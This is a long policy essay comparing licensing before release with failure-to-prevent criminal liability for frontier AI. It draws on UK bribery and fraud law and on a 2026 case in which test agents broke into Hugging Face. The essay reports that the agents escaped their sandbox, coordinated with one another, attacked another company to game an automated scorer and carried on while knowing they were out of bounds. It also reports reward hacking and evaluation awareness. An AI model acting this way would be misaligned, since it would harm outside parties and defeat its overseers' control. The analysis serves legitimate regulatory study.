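# Proof of safety before release or a procedures defence after harm: two ways to regulate frontier AI

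## The choice between acting before release and acting after harm

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. A government can use the law to limit the harm such models do in two ways. It can forbid developers to release a model until they have produced evidence about its safety, much as governments do with new medicines. This is called a pre-market regime. Or it can let developers release what they like and prosecute them if harm follows. Britain takes this second approach to bribery. A company commits a crime when someone acting for it pays a bribe, unless the company proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. The crime is called a failure-to-prevent offence, and the exception is called a procedures defence.

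Under the first design, for example, a fairground operator cannot open a new ride until he has handed over the engineer's calculations and the results of trial runs. Under the second, he can open it whenever he chooses. If a car then leaves the track and injures a passenger, a prosecutor charges him, and the court convicts him unless he proves that his inspections and maintenance were reasonable.

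| | Pre-market regime | Failure-to-prevent offence |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the law | The company's plan to sell or use the product | Harm, or a crime, by someone or something acting for the company |
| Who must prove what | The company: that the product meets the legal requirements | The prosecutor: the harm and the company's link to it. The company: that its precautions were adequate or reasonable |
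| To which standard | Varies by statute, from a favourable balance of benefit and risk down to a complete file of data | Beyond reasonable doubt for the prosecutor; more likely than not for the company |
| Who decides | A regulator or an accredited private body; under the lightest rules, nobody rules on safety | A criminal court |
| What follows from failure | The product stays off the market | Conviction and a fine, sometimes with orders to change how the company works |

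Both designs put the burden of proof on the company, so it loses if there isn't enough evidence. Before release it must prove that its product is safe, whereas after harm it must prove that it acted properly. The procedures defence exists for cases such as an operator who looks after a ride as well as anyone could and still sees it fail. The opposite case, in which a careful company has a product that nobody knows how to test, matters more for AI. The first design may deny that company permission to release the product, while the second lets it trade for years without knowing whether the product is safe, as long as nothing goes wrong.

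In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, Slabe (2026) says that no existing crime squarely fits harm that an AI system does by itself, and outlines a new one modelled on the British offence of failing to prevent fraud. The prosecutor would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold in the statute, and that the defendant had developed and deployed the system. The prosecutor would not have to show that the system knew or intended anything. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Slabe counts a developer's internal use of its own model as deployment. A convicted company could also be ordered to withdraw a model or run a compliance programme under supervision.

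### Approval, conformity assessment and registration

"Proof of safety before release" can mean three rather different things, and only one of them ends in an official verdict on safety.

Approval, or licensing, is the strictest approach. A public authority, such as a drug or nuclear regulator, studies the evidence and decides whether the product or plant may go ahead. For a fairground ride, a town inspector would read the calculations, watch the trial runs and sign or refuse the permit.

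In a conformity assessment, a product is checked against legal requirements, often by an officially accredited private firm paid by the manufacturer. The European Union regulates medical devices this way, and manufacturers of many of the simplest devices do the check themselves. The certificate records that the product meets the requirements, but no public official has assessed the product and found it safe.

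Registration requires even less. The company files the safety data required by law and may then sell its product. An official may confirm that the file is complete but makes no finding that the product is safe. The EU's main chemicals law is based on registration, under the slogan "no data, no market". Requiring AI developers to file a safety report with a government office would also be registration, even if people called it licensing.

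### Residual risk

Residual risk is the risk that remains after a company has taken every required precaution. No regime for medicines, medical devices, nuclear plants or chemicals requires zero residual risk. Regulators approve drugs they know will injure some patients, because the drugs help many more, and they license reactors without proof that a severe accident is impossible. The procedures defence also depends on accepting residual risk, because a company's precautions would be irrelevant if harm alone proved guilt.

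One reason is that a patient who goes without a useful drug also suffers harm. The other is that no amount of testing can prove that the risk is zero. Suppose the fairground ride has completed 3,000 trial runs without a failure. If its true failure rate were one in 1,000, the chance of that happening would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. The operator can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below roughly one in 1,000. He would need about three million runs without a failure to say, with the same confidence, that the rate is below one in a million. Both calculations hold only if the trial runs resemble the runs with passengers aboard.

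Every regulatory regime needs a limit on residual risk and a standard of evidence for showing that the limit is met. Engineers assessing an amusement ride or a reactor can draw on a written design and physics they understand, but AI developers have much less to draw on.

### Why alignment gives no guarantee

*Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes alignment as how well a model sticks to the goal people gave it. Developers work hard on alignment, and their methods do change behaviour, but they cannot guarantee how a model will behave because of how models are created.

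A model's conduct comes from training, which adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model's outputs score well. Nobody writes it line by line. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told VandeHei and Allen that the process is more like "growing" the system than designing specific behaviours. Problems start when what developers reward differs from what they want. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's account of a security failure that July, gives an old example from a boat-racing game, in which a program learned to keep collecting the same targets for points and never finished the course. Researchers call this reward hacking. OpenAI found a modern version in its own training records. During one run, models increasingly probed their surroundings for hidden files and grading code, and the training then reinforced the habit.

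Developers test for such habits by setting a model tasks and watching what it does. These tests only sample its behaviour, and the fairground arithmetic is worse for them than for rides, because users will set tasks that no tester thought of. Unlike a ride, a model may also recognise that it is being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result.

If testing a model from outside is not enough, developers can try to look inside it. Interpretability research tries to work out from a model's internal activity what it is computing and why, but nobody can yet fully explain a model's behaviour this way. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that his team at Anthropic long aimed to understand such models' mechanisms completely, but over the past year has moved substantially towards work that can help safety within 18 months.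 In the post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith and seven colleagues reported a similar turn at Google DeepMind in December 2025. Developers can also read the reasoning that many models write out as they work, but Lindsey worries that this may reveal less as more capable models do more of their thinking without putting it into words.

A developer can therefore honestly offer only a judgement of likelihood. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic claims that severe misalignment running unnoticed through a model's behaviour is "very unlikely", and that expected harm from the misalignment it knows about is "low". It concedes that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. Whether these claims about residual risk are good enough depends on a threshold that somebody has to choose.

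### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a risk of this kind became a break-in. OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never planned to release. The models worked as agents, which are software that uses tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. They had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products, and OpenAI had tried to cut them off from the internet.

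OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some may have no solution. Agents stuck on those tasks got round the controls, reached the internet and traded findings on an improvised message board. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an independent research organisation, and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's request. They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

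Most of the agents had already obtained the answers illegitimately. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could trick it into accepting those answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not run the check they were trying to beat, so the attack gained them nothing. Some agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised they were out of bounds and continued. One log quoted by VandeHei and Allen reads, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Other agents declined to take part.

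OpenAI discovered its role in the attack only after Hugging Face had made the attack public. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day, Forlini reports, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected its data. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July. It traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets and that its other customer-facing models and datasets were unaffected. OpenAI said its own customers' data was untouched.

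Neither design fits these facts well. A pre-market regime that takes effect at public release would not have applied, because the harm occurred during testing and one of the models was never going to be sold. OpenAI runs such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before deployment, so the damage came from gathering the kind of evidence a regulator would want.

A failure-to-prevent offence like Slabe's would cover internal use, but five datasets might fall below the threshold of harm. If they did not, the verdict would depend on OpenAI's precautions, and its postmortem has evidence for both sides. The company had tested the isolated environment, and the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. But OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning and did not run them on these tests. It estimates that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a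 day before the break-in. An internal team had also seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, and the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp what it meant. OpenAI now accepts that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

No law applied either design to AI agents, so those who wanted to act used the means available to them. Hugging Face did not sue, Slabe notes, and worked with OpenAI on the repairs. OpenAI paused some of its training, kept its largest planned run on hold and made monitoring compulsory for its more capable models when they use tools in training or tests. On 23 July, two US representatives introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of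 Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026).

Fifteen state attorneys general went further in a letter to OpenAI on 3 August (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They told the company to preserve its records and to stop tests of this type until it had shown that it could run them responsibly. The demand to stop testing followed the logic of a pre-market regime, although no licensing statute backed it. On 24 August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) subpoenaed the company under consumer-protection law. A few days earlier, a public interest law group had sued OpenAI, arguing that it is responsible for what its agents do, according to Lotz (2026) in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. However, Johnson (2026) reported in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that existing law might not clearly settle who is liable when agents hack.

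California followed on 16 November with a civil suit. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and created a public nuisance. According to Xinhua, he also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, having publicly disclosed 27 cases. He is seeking a court order to change the company's practices, the surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation. An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appears to single the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta has to prove the deception or the nuisance, whereas under a failure-to-prevent offence OpenAI would have to prove that its precautions were reasonable.

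## The case for judging a company's precautions after harm

For crimes that require a guilty state of mind, English prosecutors long had to prove that someone senior enough to represent the company's "directing mind and will" had the necessary intention or knowledge (Law Commission, 2022, *Corporate Criminal Liability*). Parliament has since widened the rule to cover senior managers, but the employee who pays a bribe in a distant office is often neither a director nor a senior manager. A failure-to-prevent offence avoids this difficulty because the prosecutor need not show that anyone in charge knew about the crime.

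### The three British statutes

Under section 7 of the *Bribery Act 2010*, a company commits a crime if a person associated with it bribes someone to win or keep business, or a business advantage, for the company. An associated person is anyone who performs services for the company, such as an employee, agent or subsidiary. Sections 45 and 46 of the *Criminal Finances Act 2017* apply the same idea to associates who help somebody else evade British or foreign tax. Section 199 of the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* applies it to fraud. The fraud offence came into force on 1 September 2025 and covers only large organisations.

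| | Bribery (2010) | Helping tax evasion (2017) | Fraud (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which companies | Any that carries on business in the UK | Any, though for foreign tax there must be a link to the UK | Those with two of these: turnover above £36 million, assets above £18 million, more than 250 employees |
| Whom the associate must intend to benefit | The company | Nobody in particular | The company, or clients the associate serves on its behalf |
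| Procedures defence | "Adequate" procedures | Procedures it was reasonable to expect, or proof that it was reasonable to have none | The same as for tax |

The prosecutor must prove the underlying crime even if the person who committed it never stands trial. The company must then prove its defence to a lower standard, the balance of probabilities. The Law Commission calls this a reverse burden, because a defendant in a criminal trial usually has to prove nothing. Some reverse burdens only require the defendant to produce enough evidence to raise the point, which the prosecutor must then disprove. But where a statute requires the defendant to "prove" something, as all three of these do, courts normally impose the full burden, so the company loses if the jury thinks its defence is as likely to be false as true.

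### From "adequate" to "reasonable" procedures

A company has a defence to the bribery offence if its procedures were "adequate". The law firm DWF points out in *Failure to prevent offences* (2022) that a company can hardly call its procedures adequate when somebody has just paid a bribe in spite of them. A House of Lords committee that reviewed the Act thought the courts were unlikely to be so strict, but still recommended that any later offence use the phrase "reasonable in all the circumstances", which expresses the intended meaning more clearly. The Law Commission agreed.

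The government also has to publish guidance on what companies can do. For fraud, the Home Office (2024) guidance on the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* sets out six principles: commitment from the top of the organisation, risk assessment, procedures in proportion to the risk, due diligence, communication and training, and monitoring and review. Companies already knew these six from the bribery guidance, according to Mondaq's *Failure to prevent fraud reasonable procedures guidance published*.

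The Home Office advises that a company may decide to take no measures against a particular risk, but should record the decision and the name of the person who authorised it. It will rarely be reasonable to have done no risk assessment, and a court may reject the defence if the assessment was out of date. How much a court expects also depends on how closely the company could control and supervise the person who committed the crime.

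None of this gives a company certainty, because only a court can decide, after the event, whether it did enough. The Home Office warns that the defence may fail even if a company followed its guidance strictly, if the business ran unusual risks that it did not address. A company that departed from the guidance may still succeed.

### The record in court

Courts have rarely had to decide whether a company's procedures were adequate. Skansen Interiors, an office refurbishment firm in London with about 30 staff, was the first company to contest a charge under section 7, and a jury convicted it in 2018. *The jury is out on compliance in the first test*, by CMS, a law firm that acted in the trial, describes the case. Skansen had paid £10,000 in bribes to a project manager on the client's side of two contracts worth £6 million. A new chief executive became suspicious and ordered an investigation.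 The company stopped a further payment of £29,000, dismissed its managing director and reported the matter to the police.

Skansen argued that a firm working from a single room did not need elaborate controls. It had general policies on honest dealing, one of them displayed on the office wall, and more than one person had to approve each invoice. The prosecutor replied that Skansen had put nobody in charge of preventing bribery, had never checked that staff read the policies and had kept few records of its efforts. The jury found Skansen guilty, but the company was dormant by then and had no assets, so the judge could only discharge it without punishment. He did not say what procedures would have been adequate, and other companies could only guess which omission had led to the conviction.

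Other companies have pleaded guilty, as the oil services group Petrofac did in 2021, or have settled through a deferred prosecution agreement. The prosecutor suspends the charge while the company meets agreed conditions, usually including a penalty and reforms, and a judge must approve the terms. DWF suggests that companies prefer the certainty of a settlement to the risk of trying to prove their defence at trial. Warlow, in *SFO announces deferred prosecution agreement with Ultra Electronics*, counts the May 2026 agreement as the thirteenth made by the Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes serious fraud and bribery. That total includes agreements over offences unrelated to failure to prevent.

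The May agreement concerned Ultra Electronics, a defence manufacturer facing three counts of failing to prevent bribery over contracts in Oman and Algeria. The company agreed to pay a £10 million penalty and £4.8 million in costs, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures £10m from British defence supplier*. In *The Director of the Serious Fraud Office v Ultra Electronics Holdings Ltd*, the judge, Hilliard (2026), noted that the company accepted its procedures had been inadequate, so nobody had to test them in court. The earliest conduct dated from 2011, and the company had first reported itself in 2018.

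Two pending prosecutions may produce more argument about the procedures defence. In April 2025 the Serious Fraud Office charged United Insurance Brokers with failing to prevent bribes to officials in Ecuador. If the company fights the case, it will be the first under section 7 that the office has taken to a jury, according to the office's *UK insurance broker charged with failure to prevent bribery*. That summer an accountancy firm, Bennett Verby, became the first defendant prosecuted under the 2017 tax offences, almost eight years after they took effect. Its trial is listed for September 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *First prosecution for failure to prevent facilitation of tax evasion* (2025).

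There may be so few trials because companies took precautions that prevented the crimes, or because prosecutors seldom find the crimes that occur. Either way, having so few trials means that judges have said very little about which precautions are enough, even for bribery, where the usual controls are familiar.

### Slabe's offence for AI

The existing offences all require a human wrongdoer. WilmerHale, in *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026), gives the example of a finance director who approves an AI-drafted stock market announcement that describes a contract as signed, knowing that it is still under negotiation. If the director acted dishonestly, that is fraud, and the company may be guilty of failing to prevent it. The company has not committed that offence if nobody was dishonest, because there was no fraud to prevent. The Law Commission's options in 2022 included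 an offence of failing to prevent computer misuse, which is closer to what happened at Hugging Face, but if it followed the existing model, a person would still have had to commit the misuse.

Slabe's proposed offence is modelled on the fraud offence but does not require a human wrongdoer. Harm above a threshold replaces the underlying crime, and an AI system's conduct replaces the associate's. Nobody would need to have intended to benefit the company. The defendant must have both developed and deployed the system, so the offence would not cover a bank that only runs another company's model. The developer's precautions would have to address both the risk that the system causes harm itself and the risk that it materially assists or encourages harm.

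The reference to assistance suggests that Slabe also has in mind models that help people do harm, but his wording varies. When he sets out the elements, he requires that the system caused the harm, whereas he later says the prosecutor must show that it caused or materially contributed to the harm. If a user built a weapon with a model's advice, only the wider version would clearly cover the developer, and a legislature would have to choose between the two.

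Slabe wants Congress to enact the offence and looks for American precedents. In 1943 and 1975 the Supreme Court upheld convictions of senior company officers for what their employees had done. Officers could be convicted even if they had not taken part or known, but they had a defence if they could show that they had been powerless to prevent the violation. Congress has also made it a crime for a bank to wilfully fail to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering, which was central to TD Bank's guilty plea in 2024. The parallels are only partial, because the Supreme Court cases concerned individuals, as Slabe acknowledges, and the bank offence requires prosecutors to prove wilfulness, whereas Slabe's would not require them to prove any fault.

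### Two alternatives: AI as an employee, and guilt without a defence

American law already holds a company responsible for crimes that employees commit in the course of their work and for its benefit. Mihailis Diamantis, a legal scholar, would extend this rule to AI. If a company controls an AI system and benefits from what it does, the system's conduct would count as the company's own. Courts could then apply existing criminal law without waiting for a new offence.

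Slabe calls Diamantis's rule elegant but prefers his own proposal for several reasons. Under Diamantis's rule, a company's precautions would not affect its guilt. Most crimes also require a state of mind, which an AI system does not have in law. Diamantis would let courts infer one from a pattern of harmful conduct, but Slabe thinks the pattern could be difficult and expensive to prove. A prosecutor would also have to show that the system's behaviour met the definition of an existing crime, whereas Slabe's offence requires proof only of harm and the company's connection to the system.

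The argument about precautions is the most persuasive of these. A pattern would be harder to prove in some cases than in others. At Hugging Face, for example, investigators had the records of hundreds of agents, many with written reasoning. Existing crimes also have an advantage Slabe doesn't mention, because companies already know how the law defines them, whereas his threshold of harm would have to be written from scratch.

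The law could instead keep Slabe's offence and drop the defence, so that a company would be guilty whenever its system caused serious harm. Slabe is open to such liability in civil law, where the aim is compensation, and for regulatory breaches such as a missed reporting deadline, but he rejects it for a serious crime. The Supreme Court has largely confined criminal liability without fault to regulatory offences with modest penalties. Slabe argues that convicting a company that could prove it had done everything right would weaken the condemnation that a conviction is supposed to express. It would also discourage useful work. Carrying nuclear waste serves a single purpose, so society loses little if the law deters some of it, but the possible benefits of AI are much wider. These arguments assume that a court can tell a careful developer from a careless one.

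### Applying the offence to the Hugging Face incident

If Slabe's offence had been in force in July 2026, the prosecutor could easily have proved what the agents did, because OpenAI and the outside investigators agree on it. Prosecution would have been harder under an offence that kept the British requirement of intended benefit, because the agents were trying to trick an automated scorer and OpenAI gained nothing from the attack.

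Harm would be harder to prove, because Slabe leaves the threshold for his proposed offence to the legislature. If the statute counted only financial loss, the case would depend on Hugging Face's repair costs and any loss to the owners of the five datasets. If unauthorised entry into another company's systems counted as sufficient harm, the prosecutor would have little difficulty proving it. A high threshold would excuse near misses, however careless the company had been. It might also keep the OpenAI case out of criminal court, where Slabe wants the company's precautions judged.

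OpenAI's link to the agents is plain, so it would have to prove its defence. The Home Office's principles for fraud suggest how a court might assess that defence. On risk assessment, the court could ask whether OpenAI had considered what agents with weakened safeguards might do when they could not solve a task. Its tests of the isolated environment would help its case. On monitoring and review, the unused monitors and the early warnings would count against it. The Home Office also links what is reasonable to how much control the company has, and OpenAI had far more control over its own agents than an exporter has over a salesman abroad.

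Under the British fraud and tax offences, courts judge a company's procedures as they stood at the time of the crime. If Slabe's offence worked the same way, the monitoring that OpenAI made compulsory afterwards would not count in its favour. It might help the prosecutor by showing what OpenAI could have done in July. On the published facts, a conviction looks quite possible once the prosecutor has proved the harm.

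### The strengths of waiting for harm

A failure-to-prevent offence does not need a list of hazards. To prevent the July attack with a checklist, a regulator would have had to foresee that agents would share their findings on an improvised message board and break into another company to learn how a scorer worked. The offence leaves the search for hazards to the developer, which knows its models best and learns of new dangers first. The standard can also rise without new legislation, because a precaution that is experimental one year may be obvious the next.

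The law also does not delay the release of any product. This matters if most models turn out to be useful and harmless, because the public would get their benefits sooner. The company still has to pay for precautions, but it can choose the ones that suit its systems.

Companies may take those precautions long before any prosecution. WilmerHale already advises clients using AI that they should put a senior manager in charge of riskier uses, check AI-drafted statements before release, keep prompts and drafts, and test their controls against realistic failures. Slabe expects few convictions and says the purpose is to change how the industry behaves. But his claim that a responsible developer "would have little to worry about" is too optimistic, because Skansen was convicted even though it discovered its own bribery, stopped the largest payment and reported itself.

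The offence would also let a public court examine a company's safeguards. Hugging Face had commercial reasons to work with OpenAI instead of suing it, but a prosecutor can act even when the victim does not want to. Slabe cites an analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who concluded that the new state AI laws arguably did not require anyone to report the incident. The public has had to rely heavily on what OpenAI chose to disclose and on an investigation it requested. In a criminal case, investigators could demand documents, and the company would have to defend its choices under questioning. The company bears the burden of proof, so it would lose if it had kept no records.

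The British record weakens this last argument. A public trial of safeguards happens only if the company contests the charge, and most have chosen not to. In the Ultra case, the judge considered the settlement in private, then approved it in public on facts both sides had agreed. AI developers might well avoid trial too, particularly if it would expose technical secrets.

### Judging precautions without an agreed benchmark

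Jurors can picture a sensible control against bribery, such as a second signature on a payment or a named person whom staff can approach with suspicions. AI safeguards are harder to judge, because no method guarantees that a model will behave safely and experts disagree on how much testing or monitoring would be enough. A jury would hear conflicting expert evidence and then have to decide what a reasonable developer should have done, knowing that the precautions had failed. It would probably give no reasons, so the next developer would learn as little from the verdict as other companies learned from Skansen.

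The practice of other developers would not settle the matter either. According to Slabe, by late August Anthropic had disclosed three earlier intrusions from test environments it had failed to seal, and Meta had made a similar disclosure. OpenAI could argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, and the prosecutor could reply that the whole industry had been careless. Courts can accept either argument, but they need an independent idea of good practice to choose between them.

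A prosecutor might go further and argue that, if no safeguard could make the model safe, the only reasonable precaution was not to run it. With a dangerous model this is a serious argument, and the jury would have to decide, after people had been hurt, whether the benefits of running the model justified the risk. A licensing authority would have considered that question beforehand. British courts do not face this problem with bribery, because nobody expects a company to stop employing people just because one of them might pay a bribe.

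Defenders of the offence can reply that precautions can be reasonable without being certain to work. No training programme guarantees that every employee will be honest, yet Parliament still asks courts to judge whether a company did enough to prevent fraud. A court could likewise compare what an AI developer did with what it could have done, given what it knew and what the extra measures would have cost, without knowing how to make a model perfectly safe. In the Hugging Face case, a jury could ask why OpenAI did not run monitors that it already had, and could judge the answer without a theory of alignment. Official guidance could supply part of the missing benchmark, as it has for bribery and fraud, and a government could revise it as the science improved.

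This reply works well when a developer has left out a precaution that others could see was worthwhile, but less well when a developer has taken every known precaution and its model still causes a disaster. The court should then acquit, because the company acted reasonably. But the victims would have borne a risk that the developer alone had decided to take, without any public body first considering whether it was acceptable.

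## The case for and against requiring proof of safety before release

Supporters of a pre-market regime want somebody other than the developer to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and to decide before the public has to bear it. Several writers have built up their argument since 2017. Reduced to its steps, it runs:

1. AI could cause some harms that nobody can undo or pay for.
2. The developer holds most of the evidence about its own model.
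3. Companies produce thorough safety evidence only when sales depend on it.
4. The developer should therefore bear the burden of proof, and bear it before release.

The first premise is why a trial after the harm may not be enough. A drug company can recall its pills, but Javorsky (2024), in *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, asks how anyone would recall a model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can keep a copy. Compensation also has limits, because the London firm convicted of failing to prevent bribery had no assets left to pay a fine, and an AI disaster could cost more than any developer owns. The premise applies only to the worst harms, though. If agents break into another company and read five datasets, their developer can pay for the damage.

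An example from 2026 supports the second premise. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a general method of getting past the model's safeguards, in six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and its own outside testers had confirmed this. But the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so the public had to rely on OpenAI's account.

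Advocates support the third premise with the example of medicine. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can keep a drug off the market, gave companies a reason to find out. Fines give companies a weaker reason, because a rich company can budget for them. Javorsky points out that a company that pays for expensive tests falls behind rivals that skip them, unless the law makes everyone test.

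Companies publish some evidence without such a law, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face incident, but they choose what to include. The premise holds better for evidence that a company would rather not gather or show.

### How the proposal developed

Tutt (2017) argued for requiring proof of safety in *An FDA for Algorithms*, before chatbots were in wide use. Tutt, then a lawyer at the US Department of Justice, was thinking of software that drives cars or runs power grids. He expected criminal law and claims for damages to work too slowly, because investigators would struggle to trace a harm to an algorithm and then to a responsible person. He proposed a federal agency that would approve certain complex and dangerous algorithms. The developer would have to show that its algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use, and that it had taken satisfactory measures against misuse.

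Tutt wanted the agency to judge safety statistically. One of his sample standards would require a self-driving car to have, with 95% confidence, fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for human drivers in 2012. To show this by testing alone, a fleet would have to drive about 265 million miles without a fatal accident. That would be hard to do, and a car that met the standard could still kill people. The agency could also approve an algorithm with conditions, such as allowing a cruise-control system only on highways.

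Frontier models have no single intended use, unlike cars, whose makers can also count the miles driven. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, describes three problems: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a released model, and models spread quickly once others copy or steal them.

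They suggested that a developer might need a licence to release a frontier model widely. To get one, it would have to show that it complied with safety standards, including a risk assessment, scrutiny by outside experts and monitoring after release. They also considered a licence to develop such models, because thieves may steal a model before release and companies use their models internally. The United States already requires a special certificate to test experimental aircraft. A development licence could have covered the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

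Anderljung and colleagues would license only the riskiest activities, and thought that licensing the models of 2023 might be excessive. They also warned that a government acting too early could lock in poor rules.

Later that year, Stein and Dunlop were less hesitant in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which drew on interviews with 20 experts to compare medical devices with foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. They judged foundation models at least as complex as the FDA's highest-risk class of devices, and more novel. They recommended an approval gate, a point that a model cannot pass without permission, and placed it at the model itself because flaws in one model can spread to many products. Products for critical uses might need a second approval. Stein and Dunlop also noted a limit to their analogy, since the FDA mostly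 tests devices for narrow purposes and foundation models are general-purpose.

In 2024 the legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale presented licensing as a form of advance justification. In their view, a developer of high-risk AI owes the public its reasons for using a system before using it, just as it would owe an explanation after an accident.

The strictest version, called affirmative safety, requires developers to show that a model is safe, not merely that nobody has found clear evidence of danger. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, would prohibit development above a certain amount of computing power unless the developer could provide positive evidence of safety. They criticised policies that let a company keep building larger models until its tests reveal a dangerous ability, because they leave the burden of proof on those who fear harm.

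In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) proposed that a regulator list the main risks and set a maximum probability for each, which the evidence would have to show is not exceeded. Their illustrative limits are one in 100,000 each for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and for widespread loss of control over AI, and one in 1,000 for a sudden economic shock. They do not say whether these limits apply per year, per model or to the whole industry. This matters because if 50 models each carried a risk of one in 100,000 a year, the combined risk would be about one in 2,000 a year.

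The AI Now Institute also considered benefits. The FDA checks both that a drug is safe and that it works, and a regulator cannot weigh risks against benefits that nobody has measured. The institute took no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency. It doubted that FDA methods suit foundation models, because nobody can list in advance all the harms such a model might do. It thought the methods would work better for products with a definite use, and so disagrees with Stein and Dunlop about where approval should be required.

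### Evidence or a guarantee

The proposals require less than the phrase "proof of safety" suggests. A developer would not have to show that its model will never do serious harm.

| Proposal | What the developer would have to show |
|---|---|
| Tutt | A failure rate below a set figure, with a stated level of statistical confidence |
| Anderljung and colleagues | Compliance with required safety standards |
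| Ada Lovelace Institute | Safety and efficacy, to the satisfaction of a regulator supported by independent auditors |
| Miotti and Wasil | That the system is safe, well understood and controllable |
| Wasil and colleagues | That each listed risk is below the regulator's threshold |
| AI Now Institute | Evidence of benefit as well as of risk, mainly for particular uses |

Javorsky says that a risk-free frontier system is unlikely. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) puts the burden of proof on developers throughout a system's working life. It accepts that complete proof may be impossible in some fields and recommends precaution against threats to human survival.

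Wasil and colleagues come closest to wanting a guarantee. They hope researchers will find ways to build AI that can be mathematically proven safe, within set limits, and say governments might then have to require such designs for the most powerful models. But they acknowledge that few such guarantees exist for frontier models, and for now they would accept tests, studies of a model's internal workings and evidence about how the company operates.

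A rule can amount to a ban even if it doesn't demand a guarantee of safety. Miotti and Wasil admit that experts do not yet know how to show affirmative safety. If a government adopted their rule today and applied it strictly, no developer above the computing threshold could continue. Compliance with standards is much easier to show, but a developer could complete every required assessment and still release a dangerous model. A licence based on compliance resembles a procedures defence heard before release, since the official mostly judges the company's precautions.

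### The objections and the replies

Opponents first argue that waiting does harm. In 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the Trump administration was considering whether to require that advanced models be "proven safe" before release, as drugs are. Thierer and Chilson, two longstanding critics of technology regulation, responded in *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026). They note that the FDA first approved the beta blocker propranolol in 1968, three years after Europeans could get it, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. They cite estimates that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year. Officials are blamed when an approved drug injures people, but few people notice the patients who die waiting. Holding back a useful model could likewise delay diagnoses, new drugs and repairs to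 insecure software.

The advocates' first premise also supports this objection, because deaths from delay cannot be undone either. Javorsky concedes much of the objection. She reports that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell about eightyfold between 1950 and 2010, and she blames this partly on regulators' growing fear of risk. But she argues that the FDA also created the trust on which the drug industry grew, and that the United States had nearly 59% of the value of the world's biotech sector in 2021. That figure is weak evidence, since American biotech has had many other advantages.

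Her account of thalidomide is a better answer. In the early 1960s, an FDA reviewer refused to approve the sedative while it was on sale in dozens of other countries, where it caused severe birth defects in an estimated 10,000 or more children. Officials have to decide before they know whether a drug will prove worth having, as propranolol did, or not, as thalidomide did. Thierer and Chilson also compare the 10 to 15 years needed to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months for which many AI models stay in use. But the drug figure runs from discovery to registration, so it includes research that a company would do anyway. The delay from licensing AI would depend on the tests required.

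Thierer and Chilson's second objection is regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. They argued in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023) that established companies would help write the first rules and gain from any costs that fell harder on their rivals. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked Congress for an agency to license the most capable AI (Brookings, *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*). Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, thought the lobbying itself could be seen as capture. They also feared that if only a few companies could build leading models, a single security flaw could expose thousands of products, and those companies would decide what chatbots may say.

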